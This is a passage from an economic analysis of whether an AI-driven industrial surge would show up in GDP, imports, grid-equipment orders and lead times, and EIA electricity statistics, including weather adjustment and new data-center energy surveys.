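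Technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualized American growth in the first quarter of 2025. After Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, the contribution was just under 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. This came to about a fifth of total growth over the nine months, a large share given that technology investment made up only about 4% of GDP. Consumer spending contributed far more in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 points.

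The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues, which covers the period through the first quarter of 2026, reaches a similar conclusion using a slightly different set of industries. Software and computers made the largest positive contributions, but imports offset much of the investment when they rose sharply.

Subtracting imports might understate AI's contribution. American companies design many of the chips that factories in Taiwan make, and official statistics may not record all of the resulting profit as American exports of services. When Carpinelli and colleagues instead added up the output of technology industries, they estimated contributions of 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for the first two quarters of 2025. These figures are probably too high, because the industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

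The delay matters more than the exact number. Once the imported rack is running, the computing it produces in the United States counts as American output. At the cloud prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected, renting out the rack would bring in $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, against operating costs of about $0.2 million. They conclude that data centers could soon add about as much to GDP each year as companies spend on building them. This depends on the racks staying busy, rental prices holding up and most of the computing going to final users such as consumers and foreign customers. No good data exist on who buys the computing. If a car manufacturer rents the rack to run its factory, the computing appears in GDP only through the cars it sells.

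An industrial surge that began with imported machinery would follow the same pattern. A country could import thousands of machine tools for its first robot factories without much change in GDP, and growth would pick up only when the factories started producing. The surge could therefore appear in import data several months or even years before it appeared in GDP.

The countries that make the hardware see the growth straight away. Taiwan's economy grew 8.76% in 2025 and is on course for more than 13% in 2026, according to news.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*. South Korea's exports have doubled in value, but its central bank expects economic growth of only 3.9% in 2026, partly because real GDP includes the additional chips but not their higher prices. Taiwan's growth is exceptionally fast for a rich economy, but its statisticians expect it to halve to 6.5%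 in 2027, and they list American tariffs, export controls and AI regulation among the risks.

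## What do orders and imports of transformers and turbines show?

Servers need electricity, and the equipment that generates and delivers it was in short supply in 2026. Orders at the largest American supplier were growing about five times as fast as sales. This makes shipment figures hard to interpret, because a factory already running at full capacity ships about the same amount whether demand has risen by 20% or tripled.

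### How power reaches a server

A gas turbine burns gas to drive a generator. A step-up transformer at the power station raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines waste less energy over long distances. Other transformers near the customer lower it again in stages. Switchgear connects the equipment and cuts off the current when there is a fault. It includes switches, circuit breakers and fuses, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

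Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts. If power passes through three transformers in turn on its way to a one-gigawatt data center, the project needs about 3,000 MVA of transformers, plus spares. A data center with its own power plant can do without the transmission grid and some of the largest transformers, but it needs turbines or engines, switchgear and smaller transformers.

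GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy make transformers and switchgear. The United States imports about 80% of its power transformers (the large units at power stations and substations) and half of the smaller distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings, according to *Transformer troubles*, an analysis by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

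### How long buyers wait

The lead time is the time from order to delivery.

| Equipment | Lead time | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | April–June 2025 |
| Step-up transformers | 144 weeks on average | April–June 2025 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | April–June 2025 |
| Bushings | About two years | September 2026 |
| Large gas turbines | Delivery in 2030 to 2032 | December 2026 |

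The averages come from Wood Mackenzie's surveys, reported in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). The wait for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal casing, comes from Patel (2026), *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. The turbine dates are the delivery slots GE Vernova was selling, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

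The transformer averages are more than a year old, although Wood Mackenzie published them within about two months. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still gave 128 weeks as the current figure in August 2026. Reports from 2026 mostly quote the longest waits. The accounting firm PwC reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The lender CoBank found waits of three or four years in some cases, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. The longest waits don't show whether the typical wait has changed, so it is unclear whether the transformer shortage got worse in 2026.

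### What is in the order books?

Manufacturers usually report their backlogs in money rather than months of work. The next table gives growth rates that exclude acquisitions and exchange-rate changes.

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July–September 2026 | Year to September 2026 |
| New orders | $29 billion (+96%) | €68.1 billion (+18.8%) |
| Revenue | $12.6 billion (+18%) | €44.2 billion (+15.5%) |
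| Backlog at the end | $197 billion | €164 billion |
| Publication lag | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |

The order backlogs of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy each amount to about four years of revenue. But GE Vernova's includes years of maintenance work as well as new machines, and a company's backlog can also grow when it acquires another company. GE Vernova's backlog grew by $13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which $5 billion came from acquiring the transformer maker Prolec GE. The figures come from GE Vernova (2026), Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* and *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*.

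Gigawatts are a better measure of turbine orders than dollars, because price rises and maintenance contracts don't affect them. GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract in September 2025 and 122 gigawatts a year later. Those 122 gigawatts would take about four years to build at 30 gigawatts a year, the capacity the company plans to reach by 2030.

For some of those gigawatts, customers have only paid to reserve a slot in the production schedule. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027, with at least 90 in firm orders and most of the rest in reservations. If none of the reservations became orders, the total could shrink by about 40%, but the company would still have three years of work at 30 gigawatts a year.

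A single customer can make a large difference to orders. GE Vernova has a contract to supply almost 8 gigawatts of equipment at one site in Ohio for SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. MarketBeat reports that GE Vernova has collected more than half the price, but expects no material revenue for about 18 months and no pickup in shipments until 2028 and 2029. The contract is therefore strong evidence of plans to build, years before the site appears in electricity statistics.

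Orders also vary from quarter to quarter. GE Vernova's grid-equipment division received 9% fewer orders in the third quarter while the company's total nearly doubled, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026). In the fourth quarter the division booked a $1.5 billion transmission project in India, and Strazik expected its best quarter of the year.

### When orders double and deliveries can't

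Suppose transformer factories normally receive 100 orders a year, deliver 100 transformers a year and have a backlog of 100 orders. Orders then double and stay at 200 a year, but the factories can raise deliveries by only 10% a year. Buyers compete for places in the production schedule, and we assume this raises prices by 15% a year.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
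| Deliveries | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 |
| Backlog at year end | 100 | 190 | 269 | 336 |
| Wait at current output, in years | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Price index | 100 | 115 | 132 | 152 |
| Value of deliveries (before = 100) | 100 | 127 | 160 | 202 |

If all the transformers came from abroad, the number imported would rise 10% a year whether orders had doubled or quadrupled, although the backlog after one year would be 390 instead of 190 if they had quadrupled. The value of imports would double in three years, while the number imported would rise by only a third. Orders would grow 100% in the first year and not at all in the second, which could look like the end of a boom even though customers still wanted far more transformers than the factories could make.

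Deliveries are just as uninformative when demand falls. If orders dropped to 80 in year 4, the factories could work through their backlog and keep raising deliveries by 10% a year through year 6, so imports could set records for three years after the boom had ended.

GE Vernova's third quarter looked much like year 1, with orders up 96% and revenue up 18%. Waiting times and backlogs are also limited as evidence, because some buyers give up waiting. pv magazine reports that some are refurbishing old transformers, and Crusoe settled for a different kind of turbine at Abilene. The original equipment makers' backlogs don't include this demand.

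### Prices and imports

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly producer price index for transformers, usually about two weeks after the month ends. Producer prices are what manufacturers receive, so they respond to a shortage well before new factories open. Among private estimates, Thomas and colleagues found that American prices had risen since 2019 by 77% for power transformers, 45% for step-up transformers and 78% to 95% for distribution transformers. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, put the overall rise at 79%, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026).

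Steel and copper explain part of this, but probably not most of the more recent increases. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled as demand exceeded capacity. Gas turbines are still getting more expensive, and new contracts at GE Vernova cost 10% to 20% more than comparable ones at the end of 2025. Overall, American producer prices rose 6.5% in the year to May 2026.

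Large transformers have their own customs code, 8504.23, which covers liquid-filled units above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), according to Wove's *Having a power handling capacity exceeding 10,000 kVA*. American trade statistics give both their value and their number, with the usual five-week lag. But a 12 MVA transformer and a 500 MVA one each count as one unit, so the number of units is a poor measure of capacity.

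South Korean customs data give some idea of the growth in value. South Korea exported $691 million of transformers in this size class to the United States in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won*. In 2022 its exports to the whole world were $411 million, according to Mexico's Ministry of Economy's *Liquid Dielectric Transformers, Power> 10,000 Kva*. Higher prices account for some of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* puts the cost of a large 211 MVA step-up transformer at almost $3 million in 2024. At that price, $691 million would buy roughly 230, but the actual number could be quite different because sizes vary so much.

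In 2022, the United States imported $641 million worth of transformers in the next size down, from 650 to 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, according to *Liquid Dielectric Transformers, Power> 650 Kva but <= 10,000 Kva* from Mexico's Ministry of Economy. This class also matters for a surge because it includes transformers that serve individual factories.

### How much of the demand comes from AI?

Much of the transformer shortage began before the AI build-out became large. Average lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Chopra, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Demand for step-up transformers has grown 274% since 2019, the fastest of any type, which Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes to renewable energy. Every wind or solar farm needs one to connect to the transmission grid. Tax-credit deadlines can also bunch these orders together.

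Replacing ageing equipment adds a large but steadier demand. A 2024 Department of Energy study cited by Thomas and colleagues found that about 40 million distribution transformers, 55% of those in service, were more than 33 years old. Storms add to demand unpredictably, and Wood Mackenzie reports that the average medium-to-large utility's annual storm repair bill rose from about $50 million to $250 million in four or five years. Neither ageing equipment nor storms would easily explain a sudden doubling of orders for large gas turbines.

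Tariffs can raise or lower imports. Buyers may import transformers early to avoid a tariff, or cancel orders once it makes the transformers too expensive. American import values exclude the duty, so a tariff can raise what a utility pays without raising the recorded value of its imports. Tariffs on materials such as copper also raise the cost of transformers made in the United States.

Data centers account for a growing share of spending on power equipment, but forecasts of that share vary. Wood Mackenzie expected American spending on power equipment for data centers to reach as much as $65 billion by 2030, up from $2.6 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026). That would be 30% of a $215 billion market, whereas T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges* gives a share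 of 40%. In the same forecast, purchases of medium-voltage switchgear rise from 786 to 4,698 units, according to the American Public Power Association. Spending would grow 25-fold but switchgear units only sixfold. That gap is too wide for price rises to explain, so the two figures probably cover different equipment.

Sales broken down by type of customer are better evidence. Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, reported that data centers' purchases had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). An industrial surge should produce similar growth in sales to steelworks, machinery makers and other factories. Siemens Energy's American orders rose 70.8% in its last financial year, but utilities modernising their grids buy much of the same equipment. The company's chief executive stresses that data centers are only part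 of the business (cash.ch, *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten*).

Long waits also encourage buyers to order more than they need. Utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, and lead times fell once the stockpiles were full, so those orders overstated lasting demand. Some developers now pay extra for production slots before choosing a site, and EC&M's *Tight Supply Chains and Tighter Tax Credit Deadlines Exacerbate Challenges* (2026), which a transformer manufacturer sponsored, warns buyers against spreading orders across several suppliers. But an early order can turn out to meet real demand. The oil company Chevron ordered seven turbines about two years before Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity from them.

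POWER Magazine reports that some equipment brokers go further and argue that there is no real shortage and that buyers are looking in too few places. The brokers may be right about standard models, which buyers can sometimes find in stock, but their claim is harder to believe for large custom-built transformers, because manufacturers couldn't have quadrupled their margins if buyers had plenty of alternatives.

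### When the manufacturers expand

Expansion by equipment manufacturers is closer to the self-reinforcing growth of an industrial surge than data center construction is, even if data centers are the first customers. A new transformer factory adds to the supply of transformers that data centers use up. Some of its transformers will power other factories, and some of those factories might make steel, copper wire or machinery for the next transformer plant.

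Some of this expansion is under way. Hitachi Energy is investing over $1 billion in the United States, including a transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, that should open in 2028. Siemens has raised its commitment to a transformer factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $421 million. Worldwide, nearly 200,000 MVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity should open in 2026, according to Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*. At 3,000 MVA per gigawatt, that could serve about 67 gigawatts of new demand a year if none of the transformers replaced old ones. Waiting times could therefore fall in the next few years even if demand doesn't fall.

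GE Vernova's planned expansion would meet only part of the electricity demand from an industrial surge. If the company made 30 gigawatts of turbines a year, all for the United States, and they ran at 60% of capacity, each year's production could add about 158 terawatt-hours to annual electricity supply. Growth at the wartime American or recent Chinese pace would require adding about 500 terawatt-hours each year. Other turbine makers, solar panels and wind farms would have to supply the rest, and the gap would be larger in practice because GE Vernova sells its turbines all over the world.

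The machines inside these factories also have long lead times. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, told pv magazine that some of its factory equipment takes two to four years to obtain. New machines at GE Vernova then need another six to 12 months to reach planned output. Part of the wait may be a queue that would shorten as equipment suppliers expanded, but with waits this long, transformer production couldn't double every year as output does in Binder's model. Orders for this equipment would be an earlier sign of expansion than the transformers themselves.

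Manufacturers also remember the last decade, when demand was flat and some factories closed. BloombergNEF's Eva Gonzalez Isla says they are wary of investing in case this is "another quick wave". Strazik thinks GE Vernova can meet current demand without investing more than it has already planned, though he isn't ruling out production above 30 gigawatts. This looks more like companies responding to full order books than the start of repeated expansion. A second round of new plants, begun before the first had worked through the backlog, would be much stronger evidence of a surge, especially if factories were buying most of the equipment.

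Manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that a shortage of skilled workers was a key reason they hadn't raised output to match demand. If AI and robots began to do that work, deliveries should grow much faster than employment, and waiting times and prices could fall even as orders kept rising. Siemens Energy's revenue grew 15.5% in its last financial year while its workforce grew only about 5%, but higher prices for turbines and grid equipment could explain much of the difference.

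## What does electricity use show, and how soon?

Electricity use reflects activity at data centers and factories that have already opened, so it is firmer evidence than a connection request or a building plan. In November 2026 the EIA expected commercial customers, a class that includes most data centers, to buy 3.6% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025. It expected industrial customers to pass their 2000 record only in 2027, and by only 2%, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026). These figures fit an AI build-out without an industrial surge. But weather and later corrections can change the figures by tens of terawatt-hours, and the figures can omit power that data centers generate themselves.

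### Three sources and their lags

EIA (2025) describes ten surveys of the electricity industry, some annual, some monthly and one daily. Three of them matter most for detecting a surge.

| Source | What it covers | Smallest unit | Usual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly Electric Grid Monitor | Demand on the grid | Grid area, by hour | An hour or two |
| Monthly utility survey | Sales by class of customer | State, by month | About eight weeks |
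| Annual utility survey | Sales by class of customer | Single utility, by year | About nine months |

The hourly data come from balancing authorities such as ERCOT and PJM, which keep supply equal to demand in their parts of the grid. These data show the effect of a heat wave on demand the same afternoon, but they don't show who is using the power. The monthly survey separates homes from businesses, but it covers only a sample of utilities, and the EIA estimates the rest. The annual survey covers nearly all of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities.

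The source notes to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) give an idea of the delays. Preliminary figures for all of 2025 were available in February 2026, and final figures for 2024 came out in October 2025. If a large factory started up in January 2026, its power use would therefore appear in the hourly data the same day, in the state sales figures around the end of March, and in the final annual figures in October 2027.

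The EIA also publishes a monthly forecast, which can seem more up to date than it is. Six days after the third quarter ended, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for October reported that electricity use in the quarter was 4% higher than a year earlier. The monthly survey, which lags by eight weeks, would have covered July but not August or September, so much of the 4% was an estimate.

### Why data centers disappear into the commercial class

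Utilities report their sales in four classes: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. The commercial class includes most data centers, along with shops, offices, schools and hospitals, so a computing campus that uses as much power as a steelworks is counted with small businesses. Aldern points out in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that no federal system tracks data centers separately.

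Commercial electricity sales should rise by 54 terawatt-hours in 2026, which is 60% of the growth in all American electricity use. The EIA's text gives two causes, commercial demand and a hot summer, as Infobae noticed, though news reports on the November forecast came close to attributing the whole increase to AI. Some of the commercial growth may also come from the weather, because shops and offices run their air conditioning harder when it is hot. Commercial use rose 5% in the third quarter.

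Industrial electricity sales are an imperfect measure of factories' electricity use because utilities classify customers differently, and some put large computing sites, particularly cryptocurrency mines, in the industrial class. A jump in one state's industrial sales could therefore come from a single cryptocurrency mine.

### How noisy are the figures?

The EIA's estimates for 2025 and 2026 changed considerably during the second half of 2026. The table gives them in terawatt-hours. The July and November figures come from CNA, and the October figures come from Fakti's *Record electricity consumption expected due to artificial intelligence*.

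| Month of forecast | All use, 2025 | All use, 2026 | Homes, 2026 | Commercial, 2026 | Industry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4,195 | 4,269 | 1,508 | 1,550 | 1,065 |
| October | 4,195 | 4,288 | 1,541 | 1,549 | 1,055 |
| November | 4,216 | 4,306 | 1,546 | 1,557 | 1,061 |

More than ten months after 2025 ended, the EIA raised its figure for that year's electricity use by 21 terawatt-hours. That equals a constant load of 2.4 gigawatts for a year, or several very large data centers. Commercial customers accounted for 10 of the 21 terawatt-hours and homes for 4. The whole change came between the October and November forecasts, so the most likely cause is the final annual survey, which normally comes out in October. In November the EIA also lowered its estimate of 2025 generation by 5 terawatt-hours, so the increase in use doesn't mean that power stations had produced more than it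 thought.

As with construction spending, analysts should calculate growth using figures from the same edition. The November forecast for 2026 is 90 terawatt-hours above the November estimate for 2025, but 111 terawatt-hours above the October estimate for 2025.

The forecast for homes moved even more, rising by 38 terawatt-hours between July and November, 33 of which came before the EIA revised its 2025 figures. Degree days help to show how much of that rise was due to weather. A day's cooling degree days are the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds 65°F, so a day that averages 85°F has 20. Heating degree days measure how far the average falls below 65°F. The EIA put the rise in cooling degree days for 2026 at 10.4%, after a fall of 5.8% in 2025.

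Air conditioning takes about a fifth of the electricity that American homes use, so 10.4% more cooling would add about 32 terawatt-hours. The EIA's quarterly figures imply a similar increase of about 27 terawatt-hours, since homes use roughly 30% of their annual electricity in the third quarter and the EIA estimated that their use rose 6% in that quarter. Both numbers compare 2026 with the mild summer of 2025. The July forecast may already have included some of the difference, so weather probably explains 20 to 30 of the 38 terawatt-hours. Most of the last 5 terawatt-hours could reflect the higher starting point, since the EIA raised its 2025 figure for homes by 4 in the same month.

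Cold weather had contributed to a similar temporary change in the forecast in the winter. In January the EIA expected homes to use 1,519 terawatt-hours in 2026 (DiSavino, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026). The forecast rose to 1,541 in February (Reuters, *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026) and fell back to 1,520 in April (Reuters, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026). EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for February had raised expected heating degree days by 4.3%. That explains only part of the 22-terawatt-hour increase, because most American homes burn gas or another fuel for heat.

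Political decisions can also change a forecast. In August, after Governor Abbott paused new connections for data centers in Texas, the EIA cut its forecast for growth in the state's electricity use in 2027 from 14% to 6%. The Texas grid supplies roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, so the cut amounts to about 40 terawatt-hours. That is close to the 43 terawatt-hours by which the national forecast for 2027 fell between July and October.

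Growth at the wartime American or recent Chinese pace would add about 500 terawatt-hours in the first year, which would be obvious despite this noise. A surge that added 30 terawatt-hours would be no larger than the effect of one hot summer. A modest surge would be easier to see in industrial electricity sales, because factories' electricity use depends less on the weather. The forecast for industrial sales changed by only 10 terawatt-hours between July and November. If industrial output grew 10% and electricity use per unit of output stayed the same, industry would buy about 106 terawatt-hours more.

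### Taking out the weather

Analysts adjust for weather with a regression, a method that finds the equation that best fits past data. A simple version for one region is

E = a + b × H + c × C

where E is the electricity used in a day, H is that day's heating degree days and C its cooling degree days. The regression estimates b and c by comparing mild days with cold and hot ones. The remaining term, a, is the electricity the region would use on a day that needed neither heating nor cooling. If a rises from one year to the next, use has grown for some reason other than temperature.

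Suppose a region used 300 gigawatt-hours a day last August, when days averaged 10 cooling degree days. This August it used 330, and days averaged 14. The regression shows that each cooling degree day adds 5 gigawatt-hours.

| | Last August | This August |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used per day | 300 GWh | 330 GWh |
| Cooling (5 GWh per degree day) | 50 GWh | 70 GWh |
| Everything else (a) | 250 GWh | 260 GWh |

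Electricity use rose 10%, but two thirds of the increase was extra cooling. In last August's weather, the region would have used 310 gigawatt-hours a day, an increase of 3.3%. The remaining increase of 10 gigawatt-hours a day equals a constant load of about 0.4 gigawatts, which could be one large data center.

The estimate of unexplained growth depends heavily on c. It falls to 6 gigawatt-hours a day if each degree day adds 6 gigawatt-hours, and rises to 14 if each adds 4. Humidity also affects electricity use, and c changes as people buy air conditioners or install rooftop solar panels. A careful model would also separate weekdays from weekends. Weather adjustment works best over several seasons, because hot and mild spells partly cancel out.

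### Why the small hours are informative

Another way to reduce the effect of weather is to look at hours when it hardly matters. At four in the morning in April, most offices are dark and few people need heating or air conditioning, but data centers are still running at close to their daytime load.

In a region that uses 10 gigawatts on its lowest-demand April night and 20 on the hottest afternoon of the year, a new gigawatt of data centers raises the overnight minimum by 10% and the summer peak by 5%. More importantly, the overnight minimum varies less from year to year. A very hot day could easily add 2 gigawatts to the peak and hide the new load, while the April minimum might vary by only a few hundred megawatts. An analyst could average the ten lowest nights of each spring, using hourly data that would be available by the next morning.

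Peak demand can be misleading, as it is in the Dominion zone, PJM's name for the grid area that covers much of Virginia. The zone's summer peak rose 23% between 2019 and 2025, an increase of about 4,500 megawatts, to 23,905 megawatts. Its winter peak rose 45% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, an increase of about 7,900 megawatts, to 25,413 megawatts. Data centers that run around the clock would have raised both peaks by a similar amount, so much of the difference probably comes from colder weather and more electric heating.

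Overnight demand can also give false alarms, because many electric cars charge at night. If robots worked around the clock, as Binder assumes in his faster scenarios, factories would raise the overnight minimum just as data centers do. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need electricity sales by customer class, which come out two months later.

### What states show and the nation hides

US electricity sales to commercial customers rose by 14 terawatt-hours, or 1%, between 2019 and 2023, according to the EIA. The national figure showed no sign of a boom, but sales rose by 14 terawatt-hours in Virginia alone and by 13 in Texas.

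Utility Dive reports that commercial electricity use rose by 42 terawatt-hours, or 10%, in the ten states with the most growth, and fell by 28 terawatt-hours, or 3%, in the other forty. It fell there because the pandemic had emptied many offices and lighting and equipment were becoming more efficient. In the national total, this decline hid two thirds of the growth in the ten states.

By 2025 Virginia's commercial electricity sales were nearly 30 terawatt-hours above their 2019 level. Texas, a much larger state, added only slightly more, according to Energy Central's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers*. Virginia's growth also accelerated, from about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year between 2019 and 2023 to about 8 a year over the next two years. The EIA attributes the increase largely to data centers and, to a lesser extent, to electric vehicles and buildings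 that switched to electric heating.

Thirty terawatt-hours over the year is an average load of 3.4 gigawatts. That is somewhat less than the rise in the Dominion zone's summer peak and less than half the rise in its winter peak.

Oregon is an even clearer case because it has fewer people. Data centers' share of the state's electricity use grew from about 3% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, reported by Aldern. The analysis associated data centers with about 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025.

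An industrial surge might also begin in a few places, probably where factories already make machinery, metals and vehicles. Industrial electricity sales in Ohio, Indiana or Michigan could then rise sharply while the national total barely moved. But a single new smelter or closed paper mill can dominate a state's figures, so simultaneous growth in several manufacturing states would be much stronger evidence than a large jump in one.

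### Power that no utility sells

Utility sales data exclude on-site generation. The hourly monitor can miss it too, because it covers only generators that a balancing authority manages or can see.

The EIA's total for national electricity use includes some on-site generation. The November forecast for 2026 puts the total at 4,306 terawatt-hours, of which 4,164 are sales to homes, businesses and industry. Most of the remaining 142 is power that factories and other sites generate for themselves. The EIA's survey of power plants covers on-site generators of 1 megawatt or more if the site is connected to the grid. The data are therefore least complete for sites with no grid connection.

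Such sites are becoming more common. Cleanview, the research firm that traced the permits at Abilene, counted at least 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that rely on their own power plants or plan to. This report takes the count secondhand from the news site Grist and the Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*. The institute is an advocacy group, but its other examples are easy to check: Meta has contracted for 813 modular generators at its data center in El Paso, Texas, and nearly half of the power plants under construction in Texas will supply data centers without connecting to a regional grid.

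Most of the 56 gigawatts can't be running yet, because the total is about six times the average load of all the large American data centers in a recent Harvard study. If developers built all of it and ran it at 60% of capacity, it would produce about 294 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than three times the growth in electricity use the EIA expects in 2026, and much of that output could be missing from utility sales data.

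On-site power can also create a false alarm. Suppose a data center runs on its own turbines for two years and then gets a grid connection. Grid demand jumps by several hundred megawatts in a month, even though the site uses no more electricity than before.

Fuel data offer a partial check. A gigawatt of simple-cycle gas turbines running around the clock burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Ten gigawatts would burn about 2 billion, or about a fifth of the 9.4 billion a day that the EIA expects commercial customers to buy in 2026. But the gas could count as a commercial, industrial or power-plant sale, depending on who runs the turbines. Satellites can sometimes detect the turbines' emissions.

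### How estimates go wrong

Without meter readings, researchers have to estimate data centers' electricity use from their size. Gianluca Guidi and colleagues at Harvard used satellite images and industry research to find 403 hyperscale data centers, which are very large sites for cloud and AI computing. They converted each site's power capacity into probable electricity use. Their central estimate for May 2024 to April 2025 was 82 terawatt-hours, or 1.8% of American consumption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*. Different assumptions about how hard the sites run gave totals from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours.

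The estimate is probably low for data centers as a whole, because it leaves out smaller sites and those the researchers couldn't verify. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center in California, estimated that all American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. In Virginia, the Harvard study found 142 sites that used 21.4 terawatt-hours, or about 15% of the state's electricity sales, according to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026). Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages cover different areas and years, but Dominion meters its customers' electricity use, so its figure should be more accurate for them than one based on satellite data.

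A much worse estimate caused a false alarm in 1999. In the Forbes article *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect computers and the internet to use half of the country's power within ten years. They multiplied the number of devices by the power each one supposedly needed, assuming about 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its accessories.

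Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked these assumptions against measurements. An ordinary computer and monitor used a small fraction of 1,000 watts. Koomey's group concluded that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use about eightfold, and that it was around 1% of the national total. In a fuller study in 2001, the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2%.

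National statistics eventually settled the matter. American electricity sales grew by only about 9% between 1999 and 2009. Computers could have reached half of the total by then only if all other uses combined had fallen by about 40%, which did not happen. Data centers used about 1.5% of the country's electricity in 2006, according to a later Environmental Protection Agency report to Congress.

Multiplying the gigawatts in the Texas connection queue by 8,760 hours, the number in a year, would repeat the mistake, since approved sites there drew less than half of their approved power in July 2026. But the episode is weak evidence that today's demand is imaginary, because Huber and Mills had no regional sales figures like Virginia's to support their claim.

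### Counting data centers directly

The EIA has started to survey data centers directly about their energy use. It first tried something similar in 2024, when it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency mines, but it stopped after two mining companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

On 25 March 2026 the EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. The questions cover annual electricity use, servers, cooling and on-site generation. The answers on generation would help because utility sales figures leave it out. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, promised a second round in at least three more states by the end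 of September (EIA, 2026). He wrote that the pilot results will not be official statistics, but that the agency plans a mandatory national survey afterwards.

On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the Federal Register notice. The survey would cover every data center with computing equipment designed to draw at least 1 megawatt, and the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the definition of a data center includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as well as computing areas within larger buildings.

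The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer, which matters because the voluntary construction survey had a low response. The EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year. If it does, the first official figures will describe 2026 and appear in late 2027 at the earliest. The EIA would publish only totals, so the results wouldn't identify individual sites.

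Changes to existing surveys could produce figures sooner. 商傳媒 reported on 4 December that Congress had passed a bill on 1 December that would require the EIA to add computing sites to its annual utility survey. It also reported that FERC had approved a register of customers in PJM's area that use 50 megawatts or more.

Counting data centers' electricity use would help detect an industrial surge mainly because analysts could subtract it. If commercial use rose by 54 terawatt-hours in a year and data centers accounted for 45 of them, the rest of the commercial class would account for only 9. Analysts could subtract computing sites from the industrial class in the same way, and the remaining growth would be a cleaner measure of factories.

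In May 2026, EIA (2026) separately proposed an annual survey of manufacturers' energy use, Form EIA-847, which might help even more. The existing survey normally covers only one year in four, so a surge could run for several years between rounds. Because it breaks down energy use by industry, an annual version could show whether machinery makers and metalworks were using more power at the same time. It would still be a slow source, but unlike the sales figures, it could show which kinds of factories were growing.

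## What would robot installations and machine-tool orders show?

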